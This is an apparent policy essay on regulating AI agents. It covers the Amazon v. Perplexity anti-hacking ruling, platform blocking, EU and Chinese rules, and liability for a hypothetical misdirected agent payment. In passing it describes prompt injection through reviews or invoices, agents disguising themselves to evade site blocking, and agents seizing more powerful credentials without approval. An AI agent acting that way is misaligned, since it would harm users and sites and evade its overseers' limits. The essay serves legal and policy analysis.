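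The judges defined access as entering a computer system, following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, which they read as covering people and companies but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either the user or Perplexity must therefore be entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

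The judges took the clearest technical account from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Rijo reports that they found it consistent with how both companies described their systems. The same fact let them set *Power Ventures* aside. Ropes & Gray compares the main cases, which differ largely in whose machine was communicating with the site.

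| Case | What the company's software did | Who contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company, as the court assumed without much analysis | Company liable |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Copied public profiles | The company | Copying public data is not access "without authorization" |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Passively collected data already on the user's computer | The user's browser | No liability for that collection |
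| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Read screenshots and chose the next steps | The user's browser | Amazon unlikely to win |

Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but it still applies to the person who causes the access.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and they feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes that evidence as mainly a claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, along with security concerns that didn't convince the court. Judge Milan Smith wrote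 that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

This is a persuasive reading of an anti-hacking law from 1986, but a weak basis for deciding who controls an agent. Perplexity's servers choose the steps, and the user may be away from the computer. It makes little difference to Amazon whether an instruction passes through a laptop on its way from the data centre.

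### What the ruling leaves open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They ruled only on the likely outcome of two anti-hacking claims, on an early record, and did not rule on contract or tort claims. They also acknowledged that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose supplier communicates directly with the site.

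That second condition already describes many products. When OpenAI hosts the browser, for example, the requests reach the site from OpenAI's servers. The same shopping agent could therefore be fairly safe under the CFAA on a user's laptop but risky in the cloud. Suppliers now have a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, where sites usually find them harder to spot because the requests come from a home instead of a data centre.

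In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Enforcing such terms can be a powerful remedy. After hiQ Labs won its argument about public data at the Ninth Circuit, the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

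Contract law is harder to use against the maker of a browser. The customer has accepted Amazon's terms, but Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted them too, or use another claim, such as unfair competition. It could instead close the accounts of customers who use agents, or sue them, but it would then be punishing its own shoppers. The court protected Perplexity by treating its customers as the ones who access Amazon's site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether the ruling leaves those customers exposed to anti-hacking claims as well. The risk is probably small for people using their own accounts, since *Van Buren* held that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't break the CFAA by seeing it for a forbidden purpose.

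Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence about its own servers contradicts. That evidence could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

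### Blocking without a court

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers using Muse to shop saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon can evidently detect at least some undeclared agents. The Comet update of August 2025 suggests that such a block may not last.

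Amazon also objected that Muse appears to capture and store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without reading them. The two statements are compatible, because Meta was describing what the model can see, while Amazon objects to another company holding the passwords at all.

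A phone assistant in China met similar resistance. In early December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. The assistant had system-level permission to read the screen and simulate taps, so it could operate other companies' apps without their cooperation. Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app from ByteDance's rival Tencent, was logging them out. Tencent said it had done nothing special and the phone had probably set off existing security checks. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function, then restricted the assistant's use of banking and payment apps, some games, and schemes that reward users for activity.

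No court had ruled on any of this, but app owners had little need for a ruling because they can block assistants technically. An app can examine the device it runs on far more closely than a web page can. On Android it can also mark its windows as secure, which normally makes screenshots come out blank, so an agent that reads the screen can't see them. A phone maker controls the operating system and can exempt its own assistant, but the app's owner can still refuse the login on its servers. An assistant that depends on WeChat is therefore in a weak position if Tencent objects to it, even if the phone's owner has approved it.

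### A right of entry for registered agents

The AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026 after a draft in June, would settle such disputes by statute. It would require covered platforms to let agents in and create a register of agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. Duties of loyalty would oblige an agent to serve its user's interests, and platforms could still block agents on certain grounds.

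Suppliers currently lose customers if their agents identify themselves, because sites block those agents but admit ones that imitate Chrome. A register could correct this incentive if registration brought a right of entry, because suppliers would then want sites to recognise their agents. Signatures would let sites check that an agent claiming to be on the register really was. Sites could then treat undeclared agents with more suspicion, because an honest supplier would have little reason to hide.

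A duty of loyalty addresses a different concern, that a shopping agent's supplier could take payment from sellers and steer users towards their products, as a shop's own advertising does. Without such a duty, a right of entry might only move the advertising from Amazon to Perplexity.

Whether a law of this kind works will probably depend on the grounds it allows for blocking. If a platform only had to mention security to block an agent, Amazon's letter would have been enough to exclude Comet. If the platform had to prove an attack first, it would be too late to protect the customers whose accounts the attacker had reached. One answer is a presumption of authorisation, which treats an agent as permitted once the user has sent it and requires the platform to produce evidence to keep it out. The platform could suspend a suspicious agent at once but would have to justify the suspension within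 days.

The European Union already has a similar rule for bank accounts. Its second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, requires a bank to let a licensed company read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. The company identifies itself with a certificate. The bank can refuse for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, but must report the refusal to its regulator. The directive covers a small set of standard operations in one industry, whereas a general law on agents would have to cover anything a person can do on a website or app.

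### Who should decide?

Site owners have a strong claim to decide which agents to admit because they pay for the servers, handle fraud, answer complaints when an order goes wrong, and can respond to a new threat faster than any regulator. Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its petition to the Ninth Circuit, Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports. The break-ins of July 2026 make that description harder to dismiss. The right to refuse also lets an owner negotiate, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon as open to working with outside agents in future.

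PYMNTS also mentions "Buy for Me", Amazon's own experimental agent, which completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app. This shows that Amazon has a commercial interest in which agents shop where, though it doesn't refute the company's principle. Goldman argues more generally that server operators need the power to exclude attackers but will claim more of it than they need.

One argument for letting the user decide is that the user is already allowed in. Customers may read their own order history and buy things, and they have always chosen the software they use to do so. In a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity argued that an agent serves the person using it and "certainly not" Amazon. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other tools that a site might forbid if it could choose its visitors' software, including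 ad blockers, translators and screen readers. Agents often read the same accessibility tree as screen readers, so a site that hid or scrambled it to stop agents would also shut out blind customers.

The comparison with a browser extension fails because an agent can place a much heavier load on a site and can be manipulated by what it reads. Unlike a translator or an ad blocker, an agent might load 500 pages to compare prices, and an attacker could use a product review to trick it into changing the delivery address. Users have little reason to track the load their agent places on a site, and they may not know that an attacker has misled it.

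Registration is meant to meet the main needs of both sides by giving sites a reliable way to identify AI systems and giving users continued access through them. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who may register, remove bad suppliers and rule on refusals quickly enough to matter. Small developers and people running open-weight models at home also may not manage the paperwork.

### A retailer, a bank and a small publisher

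A large retailer has a commercial reason to refuse agents even if they do no harm. Suppose it earns $4 on each order and $1 from advertisements that people see while shopping. An order through an agent brings in only the $4. If the retailer blocks agents, customers who go back to shopping by hand bring in $5 per order, and those who leave bring in nothing. Blocking earns the retailer more as long as fewer than 20% of these customers leave. A shop with a popular subscription and few close rivals can probably keep that many, but a small shop whose customers compare ten sites can't count on it.

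If owners decide whether to admit agents, the retailers with the most loyal customers are the most likely to keep agents out, and their customers lose the most choice. Letting users decide would force retailers to handle whatever traffic the agents generate. For large retailers, a right of entry for registered agents looks better than either option, provided that the retailer can limit the rate of requests and ask the customer to confirm the purchase. The retailer could apply the same limits to its own agent, which would make it harder to disguise a commercial restriction as a technical one.

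A bank has a lot to lose from a single visit by an AI agent. A customer may be happy to let an agent sort last month's spending, but a misled agent could use the same login to send the customer's savings to a stranger. The customer's consent isn't a sufficient safeguard, because the bank may have to repay the money, and other customers would then share the cost. But if the decision is left entirely to the bank, it could refuse even harmless requests to read a statement and so keep customers from comparing its rates.

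A legal right for agents to access bank accounts works best if it is narrow. A registered agent could read balances and prepare a payment through a programming interface, and the customer would approve the payment in a way the agent can't imitate. An approval button in the bank's app isn't enough on a phone like the Doubao one, where the assistant can press it. The bank would need to require a fingerprint, a face check or a second device. It should also be free to refuse agents that use the ordinary website under the customer's password instead of the interface, because there it can't separate permission to read from permission to pay.

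Agents can reduce a small publisher's advertising income. A local news site with 100,000 page views a month and $10 of advertising revenue per thousand views earns $1,000 a month. If agents make a fifth of those views and advertisers don't pay for them, the site loses $200 a month, though the extra load costs it almost nothing. The anti-hacking law helps little because the court in *hiQ* held that copying public pages isn't unauthorised access. The publisher can put its articles behind a login or list unwanted agents in robots.txt, but it can't afford a detection team like Amazon's.

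Publishers have the strongest claim to keep agents out, because readers of a free article haven't bought anything that would entitle them to send a program in their place, and they can easily go to another site. A paying subscriber has a better case for having an agent read the articles aloud or summarise them, as long as the agent doesn't pass the text on to people who haven't paid. A duty to admit registered agents would not suit a business with three employees and no lawyer, so a law should exempt small sites or let them charge. Even an exempt publisher would gain from the register, because it could bill agents that can prove their identity.

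## Choosing legal rules and assigning liability

An agent can still make an expensive mistake at a bank or website that allows it in. Suppose the finance department that handles the Leeds expense claim also uses an agent to pay suppliers. An employee tells the agent to pay a $20,000 invoice from a printing firm. The company's records contain two printing firms with similar names, and the agent pays the wrong one, which has gone bankrupt and can't return the money. The right firm still hasn't been paid. The employee's instruction was clear, nobody attacked the agent, and the bank sent the money to the account number in the payment order.

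A legislature can try to prevent such losses through registration, approval before sale, bans or duties graded by risk. Liability rules decide who pays when prevention fails. The preventive rules now in place in the EU and China would do little to stop this payment, mostly because they were designed to address other dangers.

### Duties graded by risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known law that imposes stricter duties as risk rises. It covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems or models on the EU market, and systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. An agent can therefore be subject to one set of rules for its model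 and another for its use.

The EU AI Act's rules for models depend on what a model can do. A model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks counts as general-purpose. Its developer has extra duties if the model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could cause harm across the EU. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards a finding of systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the voluntary Code of Practice that spells out these duties. Authorities presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act. The code requires the developer to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also test the model with tools and a harness, and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable.

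The use rules depend on what the supplier intends the system for. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, declare its accuracy and make it resilient to errors. The deployer's duties include assigning someone to oversee the system.

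Neither set of rules covers the $20,000 payment, which is far too small to be a systemic risk, and paying invoices isn't a listed use. Yet the high-risk duties would suit payments rather well. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy is hard to define for an agent that allocates housing assistance, because no single decision is clearly correct. For payments, a supplier could easily measure and declare an error rate by checking whether the money reached the right account.

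Intended use is a poor basis for deciding which rules apply to an agent that can operate almost any program. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its supplier excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A supplier may struggle to meet that condition if it advertises that its agent can use any program a person can.

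Customers can also move an agent into a higher category. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry foundation, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Under the amended Act, a company that changes a system's purpose like this takes over the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must provide documentation, details of known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. An employee could change an agent's purpose with one sentence, whereas ordinary software would need a development project, so a company might take on the supplier's duties without any manager noticing.

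Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates below come from the Commission, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

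| From | What applies | Effect on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities have enforcement powers; transparency rules cover AI that interacts with people | The printer's staff must be able to tell that an AI system is writing to them |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems in the eight listed areas | None, unless someone gives the agent a listed use |
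| 2 August 2028 | Duties for systems built into regulated products | None |

One general duty does apply to the finance department, which is that suppliers and deployers must take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who work with these systems. Good training might have led the employee to check the printer's name, but the Act doesn't require that check.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the use rules, but Data Protection Report notes that enforcement can start only where a member state has set up such an authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to complicate this division. For example, the mix-up between the printers could come from a model that misread the screen or from a harness that showed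 it only half the list, and different authorities might be responsible for each. Fines go to the state, so neither authority would get the company its money back.

### Registration and digital identities

A register of AI agents is meant to show who is behind each one. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies proposed registration platforms with information on each agent's developer, abilities, deployment method and certificates. The proposal is in their *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). On 26 June, China's market regulator published a national standard for connecting agents, which includes identity codes and a shared system for managing them, according to Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity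 standard* (2026).

The Opinions are closer to a work plan for regulators than to a law that a company can break. Their provisions on safety and governance contain no fines and no start date, and many are instructions for officials to "explore" or "study" something. Separate measures on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, a date that some summaries wrongly give for the Opinions. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that two popular apps withdrew user-created "agents" because of those measures, which may explain the confusion. The measures cover services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction and exclude workplace assistants. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, also treats the two documents as separate developments.

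Later documents, some of them voluntary, give the Opinions their practical effect. On 4 November, a government research institute and companies including Tencent, Alibaba and Ant published a self-discipline pact with eight commitments, among them stronger security and protection of users' rights. 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026), a Chinese business news report, presents the pact as carrying out the Opinions' call for self-regulation. Two days later, a ministry issued a compulsory notice under which agents on phones and similar devices should carry a unique identity code based on the June standard.

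If the payment agent had such a code, the bank could separate the agent's actions from the employee's, and an investigator could use it to find the supplier. But only a log can show what the employee asked for, what was on the screen and whether anybody approved the payment. The code also can't single out the run that went wrong if every copy of the product shares it.

A register of AI agents works only where someone blocks unregistered ones. Phone regulators and banks can do that, but nobody checks an open-weight agent that a person downloads and runs on a home computer. The fraudsters investigators most want to trace are also the least likely to register their agents.

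### Approval before sale

China requires telecom equipment to have a licence before it connects to public networks. A notice of 6 November 2026 from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology extends this system to phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents, and places the duty on the device maker. The maker must show that the agent works properly with the device, assess the risk of fraud and have the agent's anti-fraud abilities evaluated, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the notice, 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The device must stay consistent after licensing, and the maker must report major changes and submit the device for testing as required.

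The maker files a plan with the ministry before an update and a report afterward, and experts evaluate the result before the maker can formally offer the new version to users, according to 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a reprint from People's Daily Online. The plan has to cover the timing, the number and type of users, and the safety measures, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), a reprint from the Shanghai Securities News. App stores may not offer agents that are incompatible with a device, and unsafe products face removal if their makers don't fix them in time.

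The notice also settles the dispute over ByteDance's phone assistant in favour of companies like Tencent. App developers must declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps, and agents may not force access to an app without that consent. The AI AGENT Act proposed in the United States would set the opposite default.

Approval suits a device that stays the same after testing. But a phone agent may run mostly on a model on the supplier's servers, which the supplier can replace overnight without changing anything on the phone. Unless regulators count this as a major change, people could be using an agent quite different from the one regulators approved. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said at a conference in November that regulators could decide whether an app went on sale, but that agents learn, change and call on other agents, which makes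 it harder to assign responsibility.

Performance also varies with the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing it at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how it performed at the *Journal*.

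Testing for rare mistakes takes many runs. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that an agent sent fewer than one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account. The agent would have to complete about 60,000 test payments without an error. At $2.90 per run, the cost of one browser-based office task with Claude Opus 5.5, the test would cost $174,000. A large supplier could afford that for payments alone, but not for every kind of task an agent can do. It would also have to repeat the test after each major change. A small developer might not be able to afford it once.

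The November notice wouldn't have applied to the $20,000 payment if the finance department used an ordinary desktop computer. The Opinions propose another form of approval that might apply. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses they allow and can require filing, testing and recalls. For lower-risk fields, including office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Paying an invoice is office work, but it also moves money through the financial system. Regulators could resolve this ambiguity by classifying the action instead of the industry, so that any agent able to send money would need testing, whether it worked for a bank or a printer's customer.

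### Incident reports and recalls

Once a product is on sale, regulators learn about its faults only if someone reports them. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A misdirected invoice payment is unlikely to count as one, and the payment agent isn't a high-risk system anyway.

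Reports of small failures can still be worth collecting. Suppose one version of an agent misdirects one payment in 20,000, and a typical customer makes 2,000 payments a year. Each customer would see about one error every ten years and would probably assume it was bad luck. A regulator or supplier that received reports from 1,000 customers would see about 100 errors a year, enough to notice that they all involved similar names. A short standard form would do if it recorded the agent's version, the harness, the type of action, the amount and whether a person had approved it.

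The reports would be incomplete, because companies can report only the failures they notice. Payments are a good place to start, since a supplier that hasn't been paid will complain.

Unlike a carmaker, a supplier that runs an agent's model itself can recall a faulty version for everyone within minutes. Some customers may depend on that version, however, so a regulator should be able to order the supplier to switch off only payments. A recall can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded, or correct faults in the deployer's own harness or instructions. It also can't recover the $20,000, but it can prevent further losses.

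### Bans on places and decisions

A ban is the simplest rule to write. In March 2026, Chinese authorities issued notices against using the open-source agent OpenClaw on official computers. Such a rule depends on where the agent is used, and the institution that owns the computers has to carry it out. Zhao lists the dangers that security researchers had found in open-source agents, including stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injection. On a government computer, the same weaknesses could expose citizens' records or confidential plans.

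A ban that applies in a particular place works fairly well when one organisation controls all the machines there, because it can block installation, monitor the network and discipline staff who ignore the rule. But a ban on a named product easily becomes outdated, because anyone can copy open-source software and publish it under another name, and many ordinary browsers and office programs now contain agents. A ban on any software that can click and type for the user would avoid this problem, but it might stop harmless automation that the office has used for years. Staff may also move the work to their own phones, where the institution has less control.

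The EU mainly bans practices. The Commission considers the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities especially relevant to agents. Such bans apply everywhere, but enforcing them requires proof of what the system did, which is much harder to obtain than proof that a program was on a computer.

A ban can also apply to particular decisions. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only users may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about autonomous decisions and have the final say. For contracts, Hacker and Holweg (2026) similarly propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI system.

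The Opinions don't say which decisions belong in which class. For a finance department, a sensible division might look like this.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only a person may decide | Changing a supplier's bank details; any payment over $10,000 |
| The agent may act after authorisation | Smaller payments to suppliers the company has paid before |
| The agent may decide | Reading invoices; matching them to orders; preparing drafts |

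The $10,000 limit would have required the employee to make the payment personally. A rule that covered only new suppliers would have missed the mistake, because both printers were already in the company's records. The limit isn't a complete safeguard, since Yan found that people often approve actions they shouldn't. An approval screen that showed the name on the invoice beside the name on the account would help more than a plain "Approve" button.

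The rule also has to bind someone who can comply with it and be penalised for breaking it. The Opinions say that agents must not exceed the user's authorisation, but an agent can't be fined. A law would have to require the supplier to build the limit into the harness and the deployer to leave it switched on. The People's Daily Online article quotes a Chinese research institute's list of agent risks, which includes agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking and leave no approval record. If a limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the company may not learn that the agent has broken it.

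### Who bears the loss first

Once the money has gone, the company's first claim is against the bankrupt printer, which has no right to keep a payment it wasn't owed. The company will probably recover only a fraction. A claim against the bank is also unlikely to succeed, because under EU payment rules a bank that pays the account number in an order has generally carried out the order correctly, though it has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

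Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer if they don't match. The warning wouldn't have appeared in this case, because the agent selected both the name and the account number of the wrong printer. If it had typed a wrong number beside the right name, the agent would have received a warning designed for a human and might have clicked past it.

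The company still owes the right printer $20,000, so it will pay twice unless it can pass on the loss. The remaining parties who could bear the loss are the employee who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the agent and the supplier that built it.

### What agency law can settle

Agency law governs people, called agents, who act for others, called principals. When an agent acts with the principal's authority, the principal is responsible for the result. This authority can be apparent, meaning that the principal has led an outsider to believe the agent has permission. An agent who goes beyond their authority may have to compensate the principal.

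An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. Courts can treat it as a tool instead, as the Ninth Circuit did under an anti-hacking law in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, has a similar effect for contracts, because it lets programs form them even if no person reviewed what the programs did. If the payment agent had mistakenly ordered $20,000 of leaflets, the company would probably have had to pay for them unless the printer had reason to suspect a mistake.

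This is a good rule for outsiders, who can't see what instructions a company gave its software. It also gives the company a reason to limit the agent's permissions. But it does little to settle how the company and the supplier should divide the loss. A company can sue, or at least dismiss, a bookkeeper who ignores instructions, but neither threat affects a model. The nearest substitute is a claim against the supplier, which depends on contract terms and proof of fault.

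The case for holding the employee liable is the weakest. They gave a correct instruction, didn't choose the agent and can't change how it works. Employers usually bear the cost of ordinary mistakes at work, and it would be strange to treat an employee more harshly for a mistake the software made. The case is stronger against an employee who deliberately bypassed a company rule or used a private agent without permission.

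### Fault and the cost of a check

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued a 24-article Opinion on AI disputes. The Opinion builds on existing laws because China has no dedicated AI law, according to the court's announcement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Article 3 generally bases liability on fault, unless a statute provides for liability without fault or presumes fault. Courts are to consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the possible harm and whether prevention was technically possible, according to 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), a law professor's commentary in China's Legal Daily.

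Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. This makes sense for the printer mix-up. An employee who approves every click can fairly be held responsible for the result, but one who was in a meeting while the agent worked could not have foreseen the mistake.

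American courts sometimes test for carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is careless when:

*B* < *P* × *L*

A deployer makes nearly the same comparison when deciding whether to add a confirmation step. Suppose the agent sends one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account and the average payment is $20,000. The expected loss is $10 per payment. A three-minute check by someone who earns $40 an hour costs $2 and, if it catches 80% of errors, prevents $8 of that loss. A company that left out this check would be careless by Hand's test.

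The supplier could have prevented the mistake even more cheaply. For less than a cent, its harness could have compared the account number on the invoice with the one in the payment form and stopped if they differed. If this check would catch nearly all such errors, the supplier was careless too. A court might then assign 60% of the loss ($12,000) to the supplier and 40% ($8,000) to the company.

However, the company may not recover its $12,000. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have a contract, leaving the matter to the contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid. For an agent that costs $200 a month, a cap of one year's fees would be $2,400, and the company would bear the other $17,600. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers have sometimes shifted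 risk management onto users who have little practical control over the risk. A rule that made such caps unenforceable when a supplier left out a cheap, standard safeguard would correct this without making the supplier pay for every error.

### Liability without fault

Proving fault is expensive when the supplier holds the model, the test results and often the logs. Under strict liability, the company would not have to prove fault. The supplier could spread the cost across its customers and would have a reason to fix flaws before anyone sued. The main objection is that customers would have less reason to check. A company that knew the supplier would refund every misdirected payment might drop the $2 check, and the supplier would have to charge careful customers for losses that careless ones failed to prevent.

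The Chinese court kept stricter rules for AI in physical products. According to Legal Daily's commentary, self-driving cars and similar machines come under product liability, which depends on whether the product had a defect. Courts are to consider the product's purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. The same model could therefore come under stricter rules when it drives a delivery robot than when it pays an invoice.

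Strict liability has different limits in the EU, where the 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. The directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The wrong payment would therefore fall outside strict liability in both systems.

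In China, someone who provides open-source code modules free of charge and discloses their functions and security risks may escape liability under the court's Opinion, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper. The provision is among the rules on intellectual property, so it may not cover a lost payment. If it does, a company that runs a free open-source agent will usually bear the loss alone.

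The court left other questions open. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that Chinese courts have ruled both for and against providers in cases about false statements by AI. It also reports that the court's judicial committee wanted its guidance to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. But a fault rule can do this only if claimants can prove what a company should have done.

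### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight, according to Wells (2026), *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" and said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

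Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about both deceptive safety claims and a danger to the public. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, such as safety, and lets the state ask a court to end the interference. A company that lost $20,000 couldn't normally use this law because its loss is private. It might have a claim similar to the deception claim if its supplier advertised that an agent could pay invoices without supervision while the supplier's own tests showed otherwise.

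OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the case may offer little guidance on a supplier's liability when a customer runs the system. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, is more relevant to that question because it concerns ChatGPT, a product that customers use. It includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

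Suppliers' own tests can count for or against them in such cases. A customer could cite the rate of unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's workplace test to show that OpenAI knew of the risk. OpenAI could reply that it had warned customers, and that a deployer who read the warning should have required approval. If courts use published tests only against suppliers, some suppliers will test or publish less unless the law requires them to test and disclose the results.

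### Dividing responsibility in practice

Small changes to the story change who should pay. The table applies a fault rule and leaves aside any contract terms.

| What happened | Who should mainly bear the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confused two clearly different records | Supplier | A cheap comparison in the harness would have caught it |
| The company's instructions told the agent not to ask before paying | Company | It removed the safeguard |
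| The supplier's own guide recommended that instruction | Supplier and company | The supplier encouraged the risk and the company accepted it |
| The employee named the wrong printer | Company | The agent did what its user asked |
| The employee approved a screen that showed the wrong name | Company | A person had the facts and missed the error |
| The approval screen showed only the amount | Supplier | The person couldn't have detected the error |
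| Hidden text in an invoice redirected the payment | The attacker, then whoever could most cheaply have limited the agent | Attackers seldom pay, so the precautions decide the rest |
| The company ran a free open-weight model in its own harness | Company | It chose the model and built the safeguards |

Nobody can tell these cases apart without a record of the instruction, the screens, the actions and any approval. The supplier may hold part of that record and the company the rest, and each has a reason to discard the part that hurts its case. A court could presume that a missing log would have counted against the party that should have kept it. For example, if the supplier can't show what its approval screen displayed, the court would assume that the screen showed only the amount. This would give both sides a reason to keep good logs, and it would cost much less than having a judge work out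 why a model chose the wrong printer.

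## Estimating the effects on development and deployment

A rule that would have prevented the $20,000 mistake could still cost more than it saves. If a licence kept the payment agent off the market for two months, the finance department would avoid two months of the agent's mistakes but would have to pay every invoice by hand. Lawmakers can easily overlook the cost of that labour because people complain about misdirected payments, but hardly anyone complains about the hours a clerk could have saved.

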